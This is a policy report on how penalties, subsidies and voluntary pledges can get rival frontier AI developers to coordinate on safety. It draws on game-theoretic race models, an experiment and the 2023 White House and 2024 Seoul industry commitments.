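# Pledges, Payments and Laws: How to Get Competing AI Developers to Coordinate on Safety

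## The coordination problem and the three kinds of instrument

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. A company that spends three extra months testing a model for dangerous capabilities, or delays its release until the safeguards work, gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Coordination means that rival developers all take a precaution that each would take only if it expected the others to do the same.

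Governments and the companies themselves have tried to bring this about with public pledges, money and law. This report calls any such means of changing what companies do an instrument. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each confess although both would do better if neither did. Whether it is one matters because some instruments that fail in a prisoner's dilemma can work in a milder situation that looks much like it.

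### Why a company that prefers caution may still rush

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains how competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety. Responsible development requires spending on testing and research, and it may also cause a company to lose its lead. The first company to release can make it expensive for customers to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and staff before others do. So when one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected rank rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to cut too.

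The usual checks on careless manufacturers are weaker for AI developers. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns, however large the damage. Drug makers also gain from being early, but Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for failures. The argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist, since followers can borrow from the leader's research and learn from how the market received its product.

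In a simple example, two firms each choose to be careful or to rush without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are expected profits in, say, billions of dollars. The firm's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| Firm rushes | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

A firm gets 9 from rushing instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. Rushing is better either way, so both firms rush and get 3, although each would prefer the 6 it would get if both were careful. This happens even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the other. Trust does not help, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful has the most to gain from rushing.

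A penalty makes care a firm's best choice, whatever its rival does, if the expected penalty exceeds 3. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch and punish the firm. Above that threshold, a firm that rushes alone ends with less than 6, and one that rushes alongside its rival ends with less than 0. A subsidy above 3 for careful firms has the same effect, because care then brings more than 9 against a careful rival and more than 4 against a rushing one.

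If a subsidy works, the government has to pay it to both firms, more than 6 in all, for as long as it wants them to be careful. A penalty that works is never collected, because nobody breaks the rule, so the government pays only for the inspectors who make the threat believable. Those inspectors have to be good, though. If they catch one violation in twenty, the fine must exceed 60, more than six times the largest profit in the table, and a firm may not have that much to lose.

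A penalty that is too small may deter only one of the two firms. With an expected penalty of 2.5, a firm still does better by rushing if its rival is careful (6.5 against 6), but not if its rival is also rushing (0.5 against 1). The stable result is that one firm is careful while the other rushes and treats the fine as a cost of business.

Real companies compete repeatedly, and a firm that expects to face its rival again can reward care and retaliate against rushing. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-round examples tend to be too pessimistic, though they add that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round. Evolutionary models such as *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) follow whole populations of developers over many rounds.

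### When an assurance may be enough

The 9 in the table is based on the assumption that a firm wins the market by skipping precautions and suffers little from the dangers it creates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The essay lays out the race as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest because it raises several risks, the prize may be smaller than it looks, and one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race.

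Suppose the lone rusher gets 5 instead of 9 and the other payoffs stay the same. A firm facing a careful rival now gets 6 from care and 5 from rushing, while a firm facing a rushing rival still gets 3 from rushing and 1 from care. Each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so joint care and joint rushing are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but settle for hares if they doubt each other.

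The firm's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If *p* is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful, care has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and rushing has one of 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so care is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. With the original payoff of 9 instead of 5, rushing is better whatever the value of *p*. Askell and colleagues use the general form of this inequality to identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is *p*. The others are changes to the payoffs: more to gain from joint care, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from rushing alone, and more to lose when everybody rushes.

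Fines and subsidies change the payoffs. An exhortation, meaning an appeal, recommendation or request for a pledge that carries no legal penalty and no payment, can change *p*. It may also correct a firm's estimate of its own position, if the firm has underrated the danger and believes a payoff is 9 when it is really 5. Open letters can be useful for these reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. With common knowledge, each developer recognizes this possible need and also knows that the others do.

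But the assurance has to be credible, and a promise alone is weak evidence that a firm will be careful. A firm that intends to rush does better if its rival is careful (a payoff of 5 instead of 3), so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest firm. Outside inspection could distinguish the two, and so could a first step that a bluffing firm would lose too much by taking.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a much richer version of the problem. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its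 behavior alone. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety until safety or the rival catches up. When the risk is middling, both patterns are possible, as in the stag hunt. The small table behaves similarly. If the danger also lowered the payoff from both firms rushing to below 1, care would be best in every case and nobody would need an instrument.

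Fudenberg and Koh construct their pacing strategy under the condition that the effective risk from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together. Firms hold back when the danger they avoid is worth at least the growth they give up. Faster safety progress lowers this threshold, but even progress close to the top speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide what it has built until release can cheat and build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model is theoretical, covers two firms that care only about their own lost profits, and contains no estimate of the real risk, so it cannot show whether the industry meets the condition.

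Public statements do not settle that either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, and called for slower progress in capabilities. But a firm would call for joint restraint in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because in both it prefers the 6 from joint restraint to the 3 from a joint rush. One critic of the July letter, quoted by The Next Web in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, said that the companies "could just stop", but stopping alone against a rushing rival lowers a firm's payoff by 2 in either game. A firm's choice reveals which game it is in once the others have shown that they will be careful, because it then joins them in a stag hunt but rushes to get the 9 in a prisoner's dilemma.

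### A rival out of reach

So far, one authority could regulate both firms. Suppose instead that the rival is abroad, where the rule does not bind it, and that it rushes. The firm at home gets 1 if it stays and complies. If it leaves, it can rush too, and gets 3 minus the cost of moving, so it leaves whenever moving costs less than 2. A bigger fine would not keep it at home, because a firm that has left no longer pays the fine. Escaping a rule in this way is called exit. A company can exit by moving its legal seat, its computers or its staff, or by withdrawing a product from the market concerned.

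Askell and colleagues judged in 2019 that private AI companies "can generally relocate easily", and feared that national rules might lead governments to compete for companies instead of making development more responsible. National rules also work poorly when a firm cannot leave, because the firm is careful and earns 1, while a rival not bound by the rules earns 9 and takes the lead. The economist Christian Catalini raised this objection to the July letter, asking why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves, The Next Web reported.

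One possible remedy is a subsidy of more than 2 for careful firms at home, which keeps the firm there even if moving is free. Another is a market-access rule, which binds every company that sells in a territory, wherever it is based. The rule therefore still applies to the firm if it moves abroad, and it applies to the rival as well. It works only if access to that territory's customers is worth more to the companies than they would gain by rushing.

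### Carrots, sticks and sermons

Penalty, subsidy and assurance match an established division in the study of public policy. In 1998 the Swedish political scientist Evert Vedung sorted policy instruments by how much force a government applies, in a book that made "carrots, sticks and sermons" the usual name for the scheme. As *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* (Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz, 2025) summarizes it, regulation (the stick) limits choices through authoritative rules, economic means (the carrot) reward conduct without obliging anyone, and information (the sermon) persuades through knowledge, argument and moral appeal.

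For AI developers, the stick is a binding rule, meaning a legal duty with a penalty for breach. The carrot is a financial incentive, which is money or an advantage worth money that someone gives or withholds depending on how a developer behaves. These incentives include subsidies and government purchasing, as well as insurance terms and liability for damage, which can cost a developer as much as a fine. The sermon is an appeal to developers to act safely.

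A more forceful instrument does not always have more effect. A tax of 8 on rushing, an economic instrument, deters a firm more than a law whose fine of 20 is imposed one time in ten, because the expected fine is only 2. The list of three instruments is also incomplete. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* collects rival lists, several of which also include exhortation and one of which adds public ownership. A government that built frontier models itself would be using an instrument that has no obvious place in the three-part scheme.

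Critics object more to the habit of choosing one instrument and condemning the rest. Howlett, in *Beyond Good and Evil in Policy Implementation*, compares this to using a butcher's cleaver where a surgeon would use a scalpel. He argues that governments actually use mixtures, whose parts can help or hinder each other. Self-regulation can work well inside a framework of legal compliance, while subsidies and regulation that officials designed separately may not work well together. Van Erp, Faure and colleagues describe a similar idea, "smart mixes", with examples that include the United States' use of both safety regulation and civil liability for oil pollution. Pacheco-Vega, reviewing research on drinking water and solid waste, found suggestive evidence that mixtures work best under uncertainty and complex governance. Those fields differ from AI, but AI also involves uncertainty. The criticism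 applies more to the slogan than to the book, which, according to Olejniczak and colleagues, already noted that instruments may come in packages and in sequence.

The two-firm example shows why combining instruments can achieve more than using each alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an expected penalty of only 1 for rushing achieves nothing, because rushing alone still brings a firm 8 rather than 6. In the stag hunt, the same penalty lowers the confidence a firm needs in its rival from two thirds to one third. A pledge that was not quite believable enough may then suffice with a weak law as a backstop, a harder measure that takes effect if a softer one fails.

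Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, drew a different distinction, between extrinsic measures, which constrain or pay AI developers, and intrinsic measures, which change what developers want. Extrinsic measures are meant for developers who would otherwise choose badly, so they generally require some way to check compliance and punish violations. Intrinsic measures include cultivating norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message well and stigmatizing harmful work. The industry's own writing also reflects this distinction. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

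Baum warns that outside pressure also changes what people want, sometimes in the wrong direction. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement because people accept them. Some believe a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more flag burning, since burning a flag would become a protest against the ban. These are analogies, and the flag example is a conjecture. Baum borrowed from other fields because there was little research on AI developers. The simple table leaves out this possibility because it represents a penalty of 4 only as a subtraction of 4. The penalty may also crowd out goodwill, turning engineers who took pride in careful work into people who do only what the lawyers require.

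### Five tests

The example leaves questions that have to be settled by looking at cases, which can be compared using five tests. The first test is participation, meaning which developers joined or came under the rule and whether they included those most likely to rush. If only one of two rivals takes part, it may act carefully and receive the payoff of 1.

Depth of change is the difference between what companies did and what they would have done anyway. A company can promise to run tests it already runs, so a pledge can have many signatories and still have no effect.

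Verification concerns who outside the company can tell whether it is being careful or rushing. It determines the chance of punishment, which is part of the expected penalty, and gives rivals a reason to believe the company's assurances. Verification is harder than it looks in the table, because care comes in degrees and, as Askell and colleagues point out, it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement.

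An instrument is durable under competition if firms still keep to it when a rival pulls ahead or the prize grows. For example, two firms might both keep a pledge when a firm that rushed alone would earn 5. If a commercial breakthrough raises that payoff to 7, the pledge fails, even if both signed in good faith.

The remaining test is whether the instrument still governs a company that can move away or sell from abroad. In the example, the outcome depended on whether moving cost more or less than 2. Outsiders mostly have to infer a real developer's cost of moving from what companies did once a rule took effect, and threats to leave are poor evidence of it.

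## Formal models of penalties, rewards and pledges in an AI race

The payoffs in the two-firm table are assumed. Between 2019 and 2022, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and colleagues built models that derive the payoffs from how fast each developer works and how much risk it takes, and used them to compare penalties, rewards and pledges. The models contain no data from real companies. They help show which instrument works under which conditions, and some of those conditions look doubtful for frontier AI.

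### How the race works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to dominate a field through AI. A careful developer needs *W* rounds to finish. One that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast (*s* > 1) and finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. Each round, the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, and a careful developer pays a cost *c* for its precautions. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, far larger than *b*, which they split if they tie. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. Skipping them half the time halves that probability. In the basic version, the disaster harms only the developer that caused it.

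A typical set of values is *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner raises them even if both developers do it. Two careful developers each collect half the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 per round, and net another 1 from the market, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round, and gets 2.4 from the market. Multiplying this total by its chance of avoiding disaster gives 152.4(1 − *r*). Its careful rival gets 0.6. Two unsafe developers each get 77(1 − *r*).

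These developers imitate each other rather than work out their best strategy. They belong to a population of, say, 100, and each one's strategy is to be always careful or always unsafe. From time to time, one compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and *β* is how strongly payoffs guide imitation. This probability is one half if the two earn the same, and 73 percent if the other earns 10 more and *β* is 0.1.

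Developers very occasionally try a strategy at random. Most of the time, therefore, all developers follow the same strategy, and the population's long-run behavior depends on whether a lone unsafe developer is more likely to take over a careful population than a lone careful developer is to take over an unsafe one. In a large population, the strategy that wins is the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to be careful or unsafe. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant. Being careful is not risk-dominant in the stag hunt described earlier, because a firm does better by being careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too.

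### Three zones

Two comparisons now divide all combinations of speed and risk. When the prize is so large that *b* and *c* hardly matter, two careful developers each earn *B*/2*W* and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − *r*)*sB*/2*W*. Joint care pays more when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Care spreads by imitation under a stricter condition. Against an even mix of opponents, a careful developer gets its half of the prize only when its rival is also careful. An unsafe one gets the whole prize from a careful rival and half from an unsafe one, three times as many halves, and gets them *s* times as fast. Care therefore spreads only when

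*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For *s* = 1.5 the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the area above both boundaries the compliance zone, because safety wins there unaided. Between them lies the dilemma zone, where joint care would pay everyone more but unsafe conduct spreads. Below both is the innovation zone, where risk-taking spreads and also pays the developers more. The full payoff formulas give these results for one point in each zone:

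| Zone | Disaster risk *r* | Each earns if both are careful | Each earns if both are unsafe | Careful developer against an even mix | Unsafe developer against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 91.8 |
| Dilemma | 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 45.9 |
| Compliance | 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 25.8 | 11.5 |

The dilemma zone contains both games from the two-firm example. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 61 against a careful rival, more than the 51 it would earn if both were careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7 it earns only 45.7, so the game is a stag hunt. Above a risk of about 0.67, where the game changes, two firms that trusted each other could stay careful without any penalty, but imitators would still tend towards unsafe work until the risk reached 0.78.

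More competitors make the dilemma zone larger, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the careful ones. With *N* teams the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, and the lower boundary does not change. For *s* = 1.5, the upper boundary rises to 0.88 with three teams and 0.94 with five.

Retaliation does not help in this model. Han and colleagues added a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's previous move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. The boundaries did not move, because the unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it to the finish.

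These results apply to short races. If the finish is a million rounds away, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the market benefit determines what developers do. Careful conduct then spreads much more easily, and the remaining dilemma is instead that developers are more careful than is most profitable for them. The case for penalties therefore depends on developers being close to a prize much larger than their ordinary revenue.

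### Penalties and rewards

In a short race, a penalty works only if it affects the prize or the speed needed to win it. Han and colleagues also tried a simple form of monitoring, in which an unsafe developer that is caught loses its earnings for that round. This did not change the boundaries, because those earnings are at most a few units, while the prize is worth 150 per round.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* therefore targets speed. A careful developer can punish a rival's unsafe round by slowing the rival down, at some cost to its own speed. It might report the misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate. If punishment slows both sides by the same amount *x*, smaller than *s*, punishers spread when

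*r* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*T*), where *T* = (*W* − *x*)/(*s* − *x*)

is the length of the slowed race. With no slowdown the threshold is 0.78, as before. It falls to 0.72 for a cut of 0.5 and to 0.60 for a cut of 1. A cut of 1.5 stops both developers completely and brings the threshold down to 0.33, so that punishers win throughout the dilemma zone. A sanction can therefore work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, provided it is severe. A cut of 1 takes away two thirds of an unsafe developer's speed, and it is hard to see bad publicity doing that to a large AI company.

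Punishment works better still when it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, but this creates a new problem. Suppose punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and the offender by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race after about 142 rounds and earns roughly 70 per round, while the offender earns less than 2. Punishers take over even at a disaster risk of 0.2, which lies in the innovation zone, and everyone ends up with the 51 from joint care instead of the 61.6 from joint risk-taking. This is over-regulation, and the developers lose about 17 percent of what they could have earned.

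A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. That information usually becomes available after a technology is widely used and hard to control.

As a gentler alternative to penalties, a careful developer can reward a careful rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, though this again slows the giver. Rewarders do better than unsafe developers when *r* > 1 − (1 + *g*)/(3*s*), where *g* is the recipient's gain in speed minus the giver's loss. At a risk of 0.6, *g* must exceed 0.8, so the recipient must gain much more speed than the giver loses. Rewarders also lose to careful developers who accept help and give none. Rewarders remain rare, but a few can bring the population back from unsafe conduct, because unsafe developers switch to rewarding and then to being careful without giving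 rewards.

The same weakness keeps rewards from causing over-regulation. In the innovation zone, the careful developers who displace the rewarders soon give way to risk-takers, and the population returns to the behaviour that benefits it most. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe work at least as well as rewards do. Rewards do better only when the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more, for instance when the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* therefore favours rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and penalties once it is clearly high.

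### Pledges with and without sanctions

A pledge with no sanction, like those companies made at the White House in 2023, does not change any payoff. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that breaks its promise to be careful while its rival keeps the same promise earns 61, compared with 51 if it had kept it. These payoffs would be the same if neither had promised anything. Since developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more, the pledge has no effect on them.

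*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a sanction that applies only to developers that have pledged. Before the race, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement exists only if both accept. A pledger that then works unsafely loses speed as a punishment from either the other developer or an outside institution. A developer that declines to pledge can take risks without penalty. Pledgers work safely only when racing other pledgers, so the pledge binds a company only while its rivals keep to a similar one.

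This avoids over-regulation without requiring a regulator to have information it lacks, because developers decide whether to sign based on their own payoffs. Two pledgers work safely and earn 51 each. When a pledger faces a holdout, meaning a developer that openly declined to pledge, both work unsafely and earn the same. Leaving aside the small cost of making agreements, pledgers therefore do better than holdouts exactly when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. At a risk of 0.6, two unsafe developers earn only 30.8 each, so the pledge spreads. At a risk of 0.2, they earn 61.6 each, so developers decline the pledge and take their risks openly.

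The sanction still has to deter cheats, who pledge and then work unsafely. If punishment slows the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, the cheat earns less than 2 against a punisher and soon disappears. If it slows both by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat moves at half speed and still wins the prize after 198 rounds. At a risk of 0.6, the cheat then earns about 22 against a punisher and 30.8 against another cheat. On average, this is slightly more than the punisher earns, and Han and colleagues found that cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

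If an institution does the punishing, the partner no longer bears this burden, and developers are not tempted to sign, behave well and leave enforcement to others. Han and colleagues tested institutional punishments that cut speed by 1 and by 0.5. When pledges were available, both reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone without suppressing risk-taking in the innovation zone, though the smaller cut had less effect in the dilemma zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the cases and finds that only pledges backed by sanctions improve outcomes in the dilemma zone without worsening them in the innovation zone.

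### A disaster that hurts other people

The weakest assumption for frontier AI is that a disaster mainly harms the developer that causes it. "Better for all" in the innovation zone means better for the developers, because the calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe work earns each developer 10.6 more than joint care. Expected public losses would outweigh that gain if each disaster harmed the public by more than 53 in the same units, which is only slightly more than the 51 a careful developer earns. Blanket penalties would then be right at that risk, and the main defect of the voluntary scheme would be that it lets holdouts take risks unpunished.

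*To regulate or not* extends its model so that a disaster also destroys part or all of a careful rival's earnings. This changes almost nothing in short races, because a careful developer that has lost to an unsafe one has only 0.6 in earnings left to lose. The extension still does not count harm to the public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) goes further by assuming that a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they devote half of it to research, the advance takes 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the advance takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. The 18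 months and the 75 percent are inputs rather than forecasts, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result of interest is the difference between racing and the common rule.

The three labs race even though they share the danger, because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of a head start. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk rates. A racing lab delays another month only if doing so lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas the three labs together would delay for a reduction of 0.0025. An unenforced pledge to keep to the common pace would therefore fail, because every signatory would gain by speeding up.

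A rule that raises safety effort but does not limit speed achieves only part of the possible reduction in risk. In Gan's model, when every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs raised their research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allowed. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen to 4 percent if the labs had also coordinated their speed. Han and colleagues' model cannot reproduce this response because its developers can only choose between careful and unsafe work.

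### A few large firms that can see ahead

Retaliation is more useful among frontier developers because they are few and try to anticipate one another instead of copying whoever did best. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can hold to a safe pace with no outside sanctioner if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from it. The threat works if each firm does at least as well when both keep the safe pace as when both race, and if the danger is not so great that the threat stops being believable. The same comparison of payoffs determines whether a sanctioned pledge spreads. Retaliation fails in Han and colleagues' race model because a firm that cheats collects a final prize, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model profits continue indefinitely, so the firm has future profits to lose. Which model fits frontier AI better depends on whether the contest ends when the first company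 reaches some level of capability.

The threat also works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, so secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing at high danger however long the delay between building a model internally and deploying it, but in a middle range of danger they can do so only if that delay stays below a certain limit. In Han and colleagues' pledge model, too, a partner must observe an unsafe round before punishing it. Safety work inside a company is much harder to observe than a released product.

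The size of the prize and who gets it matter just as much. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, criticizes existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races even though several AI systems might coexist. In Gan's calculations, when a head start counts for half as much, the racing labs cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When it counts for twice as much, they raise their research share to the maximum of 95 percent.

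Safety may also earn money, a possibility the race model excludes by treating safety purely as a cost. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety. Subsidies further raise both that investment and the provider's profits, but they require public money. The analysis assumes that firms are identical and counts only harm to paying customers.

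### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers played a version of the race. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

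The planned comparison found no difference in unsafe play between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe play. Across 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after the planned tests had found no effect, so they need a new experiment to confirm them.

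If players really do respond to what their rivals do, evidence that others are being careful may encourage caution more than a warning about the danger. The model should then also include conditional strategies, which made no difference in its original version. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern with a model that includes these strategies, but it fit best when payoffs had only a weak influence on imitation. Volunteers playing a short game are also in a very different position from company boards with billions of dollars at stake.

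### Developers that can leave

In Han and colleagues' models, the punisher can penalize every unsafe developer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raise the same concern as Askell and colleagues, that AI development could move abroad to escape national rules. Both argue that this could happen, but neither measures how often companies move.

If a blanket penalty forces a developer to be careful while its rival abroad works unsafely, the developer has reason to move abroad, as in the two-firm example. At a risk of 0.6, it earns 0.6 at home and would earn 30.8 abroad, before the cost of moving. Under a voluntary pledge, it has no need to move because it can decline to sign and race from home. But then the pledge achieves nothing, and each developer earns 30.8 instead of 51. For each to earn 51, the rival must also sign, and the sanction for cheating must be enforceable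 abroad.

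## The 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments

Governments obtained two sets of pledges from AI developers, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set included a penalty for breaking them. Pledges without penalties have no effect in Han and colleagues' models, but real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and the laws that might follow, so they may keep promises that developers in the models would break.

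### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. No Chinese company signed, and neither did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find faults, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run a copy. They would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not safely do. Finally, they agreed to research AI's risks to society and to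 work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. The September text used each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark. Neither version included deadlines, inspectors or penalties, or specified how much testing would be enough. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

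The Seoul commitments were more specific. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The others were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

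Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks had to include thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. A company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach later but had to give their reasons publicly.

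The Seoul pledge had a deadline and a deliverable that anyone could look for, but no inspector or penalty. Each company set its own thresholds and could withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit.

### What the White House scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

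The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but appears in the text among the eleven with none.)

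A zero on security means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and a company with excellent security may withhold details that could help an attacker. Several signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

A lack of disclosure is stronger evidence of noncompliance with the commitment on public reporting, because there the companies did promise to publish. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The commitment let companies leave out results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but that exception hardly explains why the other eleven disclosed too little to earn the point.

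Some of the points were easy to get. The highest average, 92 percent, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that produced either and received the points automatically. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the government's US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

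None of this shows whether the pledge changed anything, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. Their automated searches also covered company actions from the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited how they already worked. They recommend that companies report six months after a pledge on what they did to fulfil it, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

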